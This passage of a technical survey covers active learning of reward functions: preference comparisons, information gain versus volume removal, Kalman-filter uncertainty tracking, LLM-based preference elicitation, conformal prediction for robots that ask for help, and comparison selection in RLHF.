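The full version needed about 40% fewer samples than random exploration in Four Paths and about half as many in Double Chain, where the agent has to follow long chains of states. Planning where to explore helped little in the random MDPs and the gridworld. AceIRL's advantage also depended on how often it revised its plan. The figures for the two largest tasks are for revisions every 50 episodes. With revisions every 200 episodes, the full version needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, not far below random exploration.

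Although the worst-case bounds match, an agent that had to walk to each state needed more than five times as many samples in the two largest tasks. Each sample also includes an answer from the teacher, so the full version needed over 10,000 answers in Four Paths, which a program can supply but a person could not. Even an exact feasible set would contain both reward A and reward B if the agent had explored only the original kitchen.

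## Asking people to compare two behaviours

A demonstration requires someone who can do the task. Few people can steer a seven-jointed robot arm smoothly, and nobody should have to swerve a real car to show how they want it to swerve. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that people also find it hard to say how many points a manoeuvre deserves, so its method has the robot show a person two trajectories and ask which is better.

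People may also want a robot to behave differently than they do. Drivers who compared several driving styles thought they were choosing their own but tended to prefer a more defensive one, so a car that learned from their demonstrations would have learned a style they liked less.

Each comparison gives the robot at most one bit of information, so singling out one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions takes at least ten comparisons, even if the person never makes a mistake. The person can also choose only between the paths offered, so if both are bad, the answer does not show the robot a good one.

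### A model of the choice

Most of these methods assume that the reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) adds up each feature along the path. Suppose the coffee robot compares round trips through the doorway using two features, the number of stretches of floor it crosses and the number of those beside the person. The near trip has features (4, 2) and the wide trip has (6, 0). The weights are (−1, 0) if the person doesn't mind the robot passing close by, and (−1, −2) if they do.

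| | Near trip | Wide trip |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the person does not mind | −4 | −6 |
| Reward if the person minds | −8 | −6 |

To allow for mistakes, the robot needs the probability of each answer. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann model with two options. With β = 1, people choose a trip that is better by 2 with probability 0.88. Someone who minds therefore picks the wide trip 88% of the time, and someone who does not mind picks the near trip just as often.

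The answer depends only on how the features of the two paths differ. If both paths stay equally far from the laptop, the answer gives no information about the weight for the laptop. Comparisons also cannot separate β from the size of the weights, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. Researchers therefore often fix the length of w and learn only how important the features are relative to each other.

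### From ranking policies to removing volume

In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had an agent demonstrate one new behaviour at a time, and an expert ranked it against the best one so far. The agent chose each new behaviour using an approximation of Viappiani and Boutilier's value for a set of recommendations, so each question was also an attempt to find a better behaviour. The agent needed a couple of dozen rankings to learn a competent policy in two simulated problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and treating cancer.

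Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also in 2012, showed an expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state. Their learner kept a probability distribution over policies and used it to choose pairs of runs on which likely policies disagreed, or whose answer would change the distribution the most. On four benchmark problems, this was substantially more efficient than choosing pairs at random.

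Sadigh and colleagues extended the approach to continuous trajectories, such as those of a car in traffic. For each query, their method generates new trajectories that the car could physically drive. It chooses the pair whose comparison is expected to remove the most volume from the set of possible weights.

In Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the probability of each w by the probability that someone with those weights would give the observed answer. This lowers the total probability, which the robot then scales back up to 1. The volume removed is the amount lost before rescaling. If P(q) is the predicted probability of answer q, averaged over all possible weights, that answer removes 1 − P(q). The expected volume removed is therefore

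V = Σ_q P(q)(1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ_q P(q)².

For a person who never errs, maximising V amounts to binary search, because the best question splits the remaining weights in half.

In a driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not create them. They also tried it with real people, and the rewards it learned were similar from person to person. Telling individual drivers apart may require richer features.

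### Why information gain replaced volume removal

A question can split the possible weights evenly and still be useless. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that, with the Bradley-Terry model, showing the same trajectory twice always achieves the highest possible V. The table compares three queries for the coffee robot, which assigns equal probability to the person minding and not minding. The detour crosses ten stretches of floor, none beside the person.

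| Query | Picks the first trip if they do not mind | Picks the first trip if they mind | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near or wide | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Near or the same near trip again | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Near or a long detour | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.05 bits |

Volume removal correctly gives the detour a low score, because almost everyone would choose the near trip. But it gives the first two queries the same score, because it uses only the average probability of each answer, which is 0.5 in both cases. That score, V = 1 − 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, is the highest possible with two answers.

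Information gain distinguishes the two questions because, like Bajgar and colleagues' Reward-EIG, it starts with the robot's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the weights. For the near and wide trips, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the person's weights would still leave 0.53 bits, so the gain is 0.47 bits. For two identical trips, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. The rule therefore favours questions that the robot cannot answer but the person can.

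Volume removal can also produce questions that are nearly as bad as a choice between identical options. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Splitting the range in half means asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and nobody could tell the difference. They argue that volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the best query usually got stuck at a local optimum and missed the useless global one.

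They compared the two rules in four simulated tasks, each with 100 simulated users. In all four, the robot learned the weights faster with information gain. Users also gave fewer mistaken answers, an average of 2.8 to 3.5 each depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. Both rules take about the same amount of computation, since the robot can estimate either score from a sample of possible weights.

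An "about equal" option reduced the mistakes further, to between 1.1 and 1.7 with information gain and between 2.0 and 2.8 with volume removal. In the model for this option, a parameter δ sets how large a difference has to be for people to notice it. With δ = 1, people call two identical trips "about equal" 46% of the time. The three answers are then not equally likely, so identical trips no longer get the highest possible V. But for the coffee robot, V is 0.648 for the near and wide trips and 0.642 for two identical ones, so volume removal still gives a useless question almost the same score as a good one.

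Information gain also provides a stopping rule like the one for EVOI: the robot stops when no query is worth the person's time. Unlike one-step EVOI, it does not stop too early, because several answers together never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if its question were asked now. However, the designer has to express the person's time in bits, and a bit of information about the weights may not improve the robot's behaviour. In 2020, Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed choosing comparisons by maximum regret, which is closer to the minimax-regret questionnaires for car rental.

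Real people also found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a Fetch robot arm. Each participant got 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced which question. In the two simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information gain questions.

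The participants had first ranked the features by importance, to help them answer consistently. The study therefore tests the rules on people who have already thought about what they want, which is less demanding than testing them on people who are still making up their minds.

### Batches, demonstrations and trial rewards

Searching for the best query takes time, and a robot that does this after every answer keeps the person waiting. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) have the robot select several queries at once. This shortens the wait, but the robot cannot use answers to earlier queries in a batch to choose the later ones.

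The highest-scoring queries are often nearly identical, so a robot choosing a batch of queries cannot simply take the top few. For the coffee robot, asking the near-or-wide question twice provides 0.69 bits in total. If the robot is equally unsure about the laptop and has an equally good question about it, asking each question once provides 0.95 bits. A batch method therefore looks for queries that are both informative and different from each other, for instance by grouping the highest-scoring candidates into clusters and taking one from each.

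The robot can also start with a few demonstrations and refine what it learned with comparisons, using the posterior from the demonstrations as the prior for the comparisons. For example, if the teacher has gone wide once and β = 1, the robot is 73% sure that they mind. The near-or-wide question would then give 0.38 bits of information instead of 0.47, so a question about something the demonstration did not show may be better. This approach works less well if the teacher neglected a feature, because the robot may start with a wrong belief about it. Merker and colleagues therefore reset the prior for such features before asking questions.

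A robot can also learn more from each comparison by asking a follow-up question about the features. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), robots that combined comparisons with feature questions learned faster in simulation than robots that used comparisons alone. In a laboratory study of driving styles, they also learned rewards closer to what the participants wanted, and the participants found the training a better experience.

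Designers compare behaviours when they try one reward function after another until a robot behaves well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this trial and error into a series of queries. The system shows the designer a set of reward functions and asks which works best in the training environment. It assumes that designers are more likely to pick a reward function if the behaviour it produces scores well on the reward they really want.

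Suppose the designer of the coffee robot can choose between penalties of 0.5 and 3 for each stretch beside the person. The near route is one stretch shorter, so a robot with the smaller penalty takes it and a robot with the larger one goes wide. The designer's choice of penalty is in effect a choice between the two routes. Choosing between penalties of 2 and 3 would reveal nothing in this kitchen, since both make the robot go wide. The system therefore offers the set of reward functions from which the designer's choice should provide the most information about the true one. In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, this gave substantially better results in new environments than inferring the true reward from a single function that the designer had written. The functions offered could be simple weighted sums even when the true reward was not.

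### When the reward is a neural network

A weighted sum works only if the designer has listed the right features. A neural network can learn a reward directly from states or images, but it has thousands of parameters or more, and computing a posterior over all of them is usually impractical. Without a posterior, the robot cannot calculate information gain exactly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues approximated the uncertainty with an ensemble of reward networks trained on the same kind of data. They showed people pairs of clips lasting a second or two, choosing the pairs for which the networks' predictions varied most. With about 700 answers from people, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks.

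The system learned the tasks from the comparisons, but on some tasks it performed better when the researchers chose pairs at random rather than by disagreement. They called disagreement a crude approximation and suggested that it would be better to choose pairs by their expected value of information.

Using disagreement between networks to choose questions can fail in several ways. A few networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, and because they agree, the system does not ask about it. They may also disagree most about strange clips that have little to do with good behaviour.

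One common measure of disagreement counts only which clip each network prefers. If half the networks give the first clip a 0.51 probability of being preferred and the other half give it 0.49, they disagree as much as possible by this measure. But if those probabilities are right, the person's answer is almost a coin toss and provides only about 0.0003 bits of information.

### Tracking the uncertainty with a Kalman filter

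Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make it practical to calculate information gain for a network. Their method, PreferenceEKF, relies on the observation that a network can often learn a task by changing its parameters in relatively few directions. It works as follows:

1. Train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and record how its parameters change.
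2. Find the 200 directions that account for most of this change, and represent the uncertainty as a Gaussian distribution over them.
3. Draw 100 reward networks from this distribution and use them to find the comparison with the highest information gain.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and return to step 3.

The method updates its estimate with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate. It shifts the estimate in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted answers, and by more in directions where the estimate is less certain. A Gaussian over 5,000 parameters would need 25 million covariances, whereas one over 200 directions needs 40,000. Each update uses only the latest answer, so the method does not have to retrain on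 the earlier ones.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including running, manipulating a pen and navigating mazes. Each learner could ask 60 questions. A program answered them and got roughly 5% to 15% wrong. The researchers scored each learner on how quickly it learned to predict answers it had not seen. The table shows how much this score improved when a learner chose its questions by information gain instead of at random.

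| Way of representing uncertainty | Improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Gaussian around the best-fitting network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing the questions instead of asking random ones helped the ensemble most and made no clear difference to PreferenceEKF. When both methods chose their questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher. It therefore did better on average with random questions than the ensemble did with chosen ones, which suggests that its advantage came mainly from how it learned from the answers. Only the method that samples the last layer's parameters scored similarly, and it took about 13 hours, compared with 12 minutes for PreferenceEKF.

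The rule for choosing questions also made a difference. With information gain, all five methods did about as well as with random questions, or better. With disagreement or the entropy of the predicted answer, the two best methods did no better than with random questions.

The results were worse with human data. On stored answers from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, and choosing the questions did not improve any of them. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the workers had different preferences, while their method assumes that all the answers come from one person. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that real answers may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the learners assumed and the simulated answers followed.

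Methods that predicted answers better did not produce better behaviour either. When the researchers trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies performed similarly across all methods, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

### Changing the scene

A robot can ask people to compare pictures or simulations of its paths instead of showing them the paths in their real surroundings, which lets it rearrange the scene easily. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use this to apply Kleine Buening and colleagues' idea of choosing environments to comparisons.

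One of their examples is a delivery robot that has to learn which surfaces to avoid. If every route over grass on the real map is also longer, the person's choices cannot show whether they dislike grass or delay. The robot can separate the two by showing the same map with gravel in place of some of the grass. For each question, CRED searches over both scenes and paths:

1. Propose a scene, such as a new assignment of surfaces to streets.
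2. Draw many possible weight vectors from the posterior and keep a few that differ widely.
3. Plan the best path through the scene for each of these.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of paths and keep the best pair.
5. Use this score to propose a more informative scene, and repeat.

Planning a path for each set of weights keeps the options sensible, since each path is what someone with those preferences would want. Randomly generated paths often differ in ways nobody would care about. But planning takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan several paths in every scene it considers.

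Tung and colleagues first tested CRED with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned and true rewards over a range of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for deliveries. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.6 when the robot instead showed variations on the path it currently rated highest. Both planning for different preferences and changing the scene contributed to CRED's results. Choosing scenes at random usually gave worse results, although random paths in random scenes were competitive in the delivery task.

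They then ran a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each method. The table gives the median accuracy.

| Task | CRED | Random paths in random scenes | Variations on the current best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying coffee over a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant, except with random paths in the coffee task. Participants also rated CRED's comparisons as easier, with a median of 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5 for random paths and 5 for variations on the best path.

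However, the researchers told participants which preferences to express: keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This gave the researchers a correct reward to compare with the learned one. The study shows that people can communicate a known preference in six answers, but not whether they would judge an imaginary street the same way as the one they live on.

### Inventing the options

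Most of these methods score many possible pairs and ask about the best one. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, instead calculate directly what the best pair would look like. Their method, Info-Synth, represents the user's ideal as a point in a space of options and assumes that people prefer options closer to it.

They also change the model of how people answer. With the Bradley-Terry model and a weighted sum of features, exaggerating the difference between two options always makes the choice clearer. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also struggle when options are so different that they have little in common. In their model, the noise grows with the distance from the ideal. If the squared distances to options p and q are d_p and d_q, the probability of choosing p is

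P(p over q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), with f = (d_q − d_p) / (σ₀ √(d_p² + d_q²)),

where σ₀ sets the overall amount of noise. Suppose the options lie on a line, the person's ideal is at 1, and σ₀ = 0.5. If the options are at −1 and 1, the person picks the better one 88% of the time. At −0.1 and 0.1 this falls to 63%, because the options are so similar. It is also 63% at −10 and 10, because both are far from what the person wants.

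Info-Synth places the two options on opposite sides of its current best estimate of the ideal, so that both answers are equally likely. It separates them in the direction where that estimate is most uncertain, and finds the best distance between them with a one-dimensional search. As the robot becomes more certain, the options generally move closer together. If the person can compare only existing items, the method first shortlists pairs that resemble the ideal pair, then calculates the information gain only for those pairs.

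The tests used simulated users and stored answers from three people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, rather than live participants. When the simulated users' answers were noisy, Info-Synth located the ideal more accurately than an earlier method for inventing queries. The two methods were about equally accurate when there was little noise. The shortlisting method predicted the three people's preferences about as well as checking every pair did, in much less time.

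In the third test, the method tuned three settings that control how a simulated wheeled robot follows a path. A program compared the resulting movements by how far they strayed from the path. Info-Synth had the lowest error in every experiment, although checking a large pool of settings sometimes came close.

Invented queries suit tuning, where the robot can try any combination of settings, better than text, where a point halfway between two summaries may not correspond to any text. The tests also don't establish whether the new model of answers is right. Nobody compared moderately different options with extremely different ones, so there is no evidence yet that people find moderately different options easier to choose between.

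## Asking in words, and asking with language models

An answer in words can tell the coffee robot much more than a choice between two paths. If the robot asked "How should I carry drinks past people?", its user might answer, "Stay a metre away with hot ones, further from children, and don't worry about cold ones." That answer contains a distance, an exception for children and a distinction between hot and cold drinks that the designer may never have listed as a feature. Large language models can write such questions and interpret the answers. But unlike a system with an acquisition function, they do not normally calculate how useful a question would be.

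Active learning involves language models in three settings. A model can interview a user about their preferences. A robot that plans with a language model can ask what an ambiguous instruction meant. And developers who train a language model on people's preferences have to choose which of its responses people should compare.

### Interviewing the user

Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow professional tournaments or want to improve their serve. If they have to write down their preferences unaided, they need to foresee this ambiguity themselves. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 ask about it instead, an approach they call generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the next question. The researchers tried three kinds:

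- invented examples for the user to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking;
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user likes reading about health;
- open-ended questions, such as what the user's hobbies are and why they enjoy them.

GPT-4 then uses the transcript to predict what the user would say about new cases.

The researchers tested this with 388 people in three domains: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. Participants had up to five minutes. Some answered questions, while others, for comparison, wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, in the article domain, labelled existing articles. The score was the rise in the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's real answers, averaged over the five minutes so that faster methods scored higher.

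GPT-4's questions scored higher than user-written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions scored higher in every domain, although the study was too small to establish the difference for moral judgements. In the article domain, open-ended questions were significantly better than labelling existing articles, whether the system chose those articles at random or for variety. Participants generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

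Some of the paragraphs participants wrote were wrong as well as incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A concrete example can reveal such an exception before the system acts on the rule.

Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, but their method did not measure how informative the questions were. The study therefore shows that GPT-4's questions were useful, but not how much better they would have been if chosen by calculating their informativeness. The researchers suggest adding an explicit measure of uncertainty.

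### Adding a posterior

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, combine a language model with a posterior over rewards. One of their test problems is planning a drive. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of ten concepts, including speed, safety and scenery. The language model reads the user's instruction and proposes several sets of weights. The system then gives any set of weights w a probability proportional to

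exp(−b × average distance between w and the proposals),

where b controls how closely it follows the language model. The user next compares pairs of routes, and the system updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the Bradley-Terry model. If the language model has misread the instruction, the comparisons can correct it.

In a simulated household task, a system that used Mistral-7B to interpret instructions predicted 92% of unseen choices after five comparisons. A method that used only comparisons predicted 82%. But a language model can also make the results worse. With GPT-4o-mini, which proposed badly wrong weights for some instructions, the learned behaviour fell short of the best possible by 3.90 on average, compared with 1.40 for the method without a language model.

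MAPLE also uses a language model to avoid questions that the user cannot answer. It first ranks pairs of routes by a score, then works down the list until the language model judges that the user could answer. For each pair, the published score is the average, over the sampled weights, of

1 − max{P(A over B | w), P(B over A | w)}.

This is the chance that a person with known weights w would pick the worse option, so it measures the person's uncertainty instead of the system's. The coffee robot's useful comparison between the near and wide trips scores only 0.12, while a choice between two identical trips scores 0.5, the maximum.

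This may explain why the highest-ranked questions were hard. In the route-planning test, the simulated user could answer about 64% of all the questions but only 43% of those the score selected. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did the filtering, correctly classified 72% of the answerable questions and 62% of the unanswerable ones. At those rates, out of 100 top-ranked questions, it would approve 31 of the 43 answerable ones and 22 of the 57 unanswerable ones. That would make 59% of the approved questions answerable, close to the measured 58%. Ranking by information gain, which favours questions that the person can answer, might have left fewer unanswerable questions to filter out.

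All of MAPLE's users were programs, and simulated users are not always realistic. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 was good at imitating people's answers to questions about articles and email addresses, but not to moral questions.

### When to ask instead of guessing

Suppose a user tells a phone assistant to order lunch. If a wrong order takes ten minutes to fix and a question takes one minute to answer, the assistant should ask when its guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This follows from the value-of-information rule, assuming the answer would certainly prevent the mistake. If every past order was vegetarian, the assistant probably does not need to ask about meat, but it cannot learn from the order history how many guests are coming today.

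*iPrefBench* (October 2026), a test of phone agents, separates details that an agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user knows. The best agent asked for only 44.3% of the second kind, and only 60% to 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate clarification stage helped agents obtain more of the missing details and complete more tasks, but also raised the share of unnecessary questions. The agents thus had trouble judging which details were missing, and prompting them to ask more did not fix this.

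A test can also check whether a question is specific enough. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes AskBench, which lists the missing facts in each task. A second language model plays the user and judges whether the model being tested has asked a question. In tasks with missing information, the second model reveals only the facts that the question explicitly asked for, so a vague request for more details yields little information. The paper also uses these lists to train a model to find out what is missing before it answers.

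### A robot that asks which action you meant

If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, a wrong guess could start a fire, because one of them is metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
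2. The language model sees the five options as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter is the score for that option.
3. The robot keeps every option with a score above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help, and the person chooses among the remaining options.

The letters are there to make the scores comparable. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long description of an action gets a lower probability than a short one.

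The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a list of options with a known chance of including the right one. Like Chernova and Veloso's thresholds for imitation learning, it depends on how the system performed on held-out examples, but theirs lack this guarantee. The designer collects N scenarios, labels the right action in each, and subtracts the language model's score for that action from 1. The designer then sorts the N results from smallest to largest and sets q to the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the acceptable failure rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q.

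Suppose the designer accepts a failure rate of 20% and has nine scenarios. The language model's scores for the right actions were 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the designer takes the eighth-smallest value of 1 minus the score, which is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. The table shows what the robot might do with two new instructions.

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
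|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Metal bowl | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Other three options combined | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Options kept | plastic, metal | plastic |
| Robot's response | asks which bowl | acts |

The threshold works because a new scenario comes from the same source as the nine. If we rank the right actions' scores from all ten scenarios, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the ten places. The robot discards the right action only if that score is the lowest or second-lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

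### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the right option stays on the list in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios. If the person always picks the right option when it is listed, the robot chooses the right action at least that often. The guarantee requires the calibration scenarios and the new ones to be independent draws from the same distribution. It does not hold if the designer calibrates the robot in tidy kitchens and the user has a cluttered one.

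The success rate is an average over scenarios, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate for every kind of instruction. A robot could achieve 85% by always succeeding on the clearest four fifths of instructions and on only a quarter of the rest. The basic guarantee also averages over the possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of nine could give a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 scenarios and calibrate for a higher rate than the target, about 89% for a target of 85%. This gives them a 99% chance of drawing a calibration set that meets the target.

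KnowNo keeps its promised success rate even if the language model's scores are not accurate probabilities. If the scores are poor, the threshold falls, more options stay on the list and the robot asks more often. KnowNo's lists are also proven to be as short as possible on average for that success rate, but only if the scores are accurate probabilities. A shorter average list does not necessarily mean fewer interruptions, since the robot asks for help whether two options remain or four.

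When a task takes several steps, errors can accumulate. A robot with an 85% chance of success at each of five independent steps would complete the whole task only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues avoid this by giving each calibration task the lowest score that any of its right actions received. The resulting threshold keeps the right action on the list at every step in the promised share of tasks.

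The researchers tested KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2-L on two physical robots. One sorted food according to a person's tastes, with a target of 75%, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method adds options to the list in ranked order until their combined score reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose so that its rate of correct plans matched KnowNo's.

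| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, combined score | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, combined score | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

In the kitchen tests, KnowNo met its target for choosing correct plans but completed only 76% of the tasks, because its guarantee does not cover dropped objects or failed grasps. The guarantee also holds only if the text description includes every relevant object. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards answer options D and E, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of tasks.

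KnowNo requested help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. The rule also doesn't depend on how much the choice matters. If a user asks for a soda and the robot keeps both Coke and Sprite on its list, it asks which to bring even if the user would be happy with either. The version for several acceptable options guarantees only that at least one of them stays on the list.

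Later systems have used conformal prediction in other ways. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the language model that does the planning. *CommCP* (2026) applies the method to communication between several agents, and *ENCP* (2026) applies it to robots that navigate by following spoken or written directions.

### Choosing which responses people compare

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to fit a reward model, which scores responses, then trains the language model to write responses that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With either method, the developer can choose which prompts and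 pairs of responses to show people.

One way to choose comparisons is to pick those on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated robots. Gleave and Irving tried this with language models in 2022, using an estimate of information gain, and found no benefit over random selection. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute this partly to near-duplicate comparisons, also a problem for robots that choose comparisons in batches. Developers need large batches because they send comparisons to many people at once. If the reward models disagree about one pair of summaries of a Reddit post, they may disagree about every pair for that post. When Melo and colleagues selected 320 pairs by uncertainty alone, the first batch included some posts more than ten times.

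Their method, BAL-PM, adds a score for diversity. The language model represents each prompt as a point in a space with d dimensions, where similar prompts are close together. The method selects the pair with the highest value of

U + β[log D − ψ(n + 1)/d].

U is the information gain from the comparison, and D measures how far the prompt is from its neighbours among all available prompts. n is the number of prompts in that neighbourhood that the method has already selected, and β controls the weight on diversity. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by β/d, the second by half as much and the third by a third as much.

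Suppose pairs 1 and 2 concern the same kind of post and have information gains of 0.30 and 0.29 bits, while pair 3 concerns something else and has a gain of 0.20 bits. Based on information gain alone, the developer would select pairs 1 and 2. If D is the same for all three and β/d is 0.15, selecting pair 1 lowers the score of pair 2 by 0.15, so the developer selects pair 3 next. The method can update n without waiting for an answer.

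Other methods account for duplicates by measuring the information in a whole batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes these as optimal designs. A common version, D-optimal design, maximises the determinant of the information matrix. In simple cases, this determinant is the product of the information about each unknown weight. Suppose the developer starts with one unit of information about each of two weights, and each comparison adds three units about one of them. Two comparisons about the same weight give a product of 7 × 1 = 7, while one about each gives 4 × 4 = 16.

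A D-optimal design can be chosen without using any answers, whereas uncertainty sampling uses answers as they arrive and needs some to start with. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) combines the two. In tests on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, the combination predicted preferences best. Uncertainty sampling did worse at first but eventually came close. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies the first round, when the developer has only the responses and no comparisons.

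### How much selection saves

The best evidence from real people's labels comes from a 2024 study by Melo and colleagues, which used stored human comparisons of summaries and a 7-billion-parameter language model to represent the text. Their method, BAL-PM, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to learn preferences about Reddit summaries equally well, and 68% fewer when they tested it on summaries of news articles. With models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction on Reddit was still 31% to 33%. Selecting by uncertainty alone did no better than random selection on Reddit.

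BAL-PM adds little computation because it runs the large model over the data only once and stores the results. After each batch, it retrains only the small networks that use those results. The researchers measured how well these networks predicted people's choices, but did not train a language model on the resulting rewards to see whether it gave better responses.

Choosing which examples to label can also reduce the work of checking reasoning. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trained a model to judge each step of a solution. The model matched the baseline with half the annotation budget, and at that budget it outperformed a model trained on randomly selected examples by 3.3%.

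The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt. The system used 100 small reward networks to predict the choice in every pair of responses, and selected the pair whose predictions varied most. If two responses are equivalent, every network predicts even odds, so the variance is zero. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-ranked pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-ranked was "positive" and "Neutral."

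With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched a standard method that used 200,000. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the original model, while the new system kept updating the model and comparing its latest responses, so the tenfold reduction combines the effects of continual training and active selection. A fairer test of selection compares the new system with another from the same study, which was also trained continually but picked two of the sixteen responses at random. That system did much better than the standard method, though not as well as the one with active selection.

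Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices. It had learned from real feedback, but its answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

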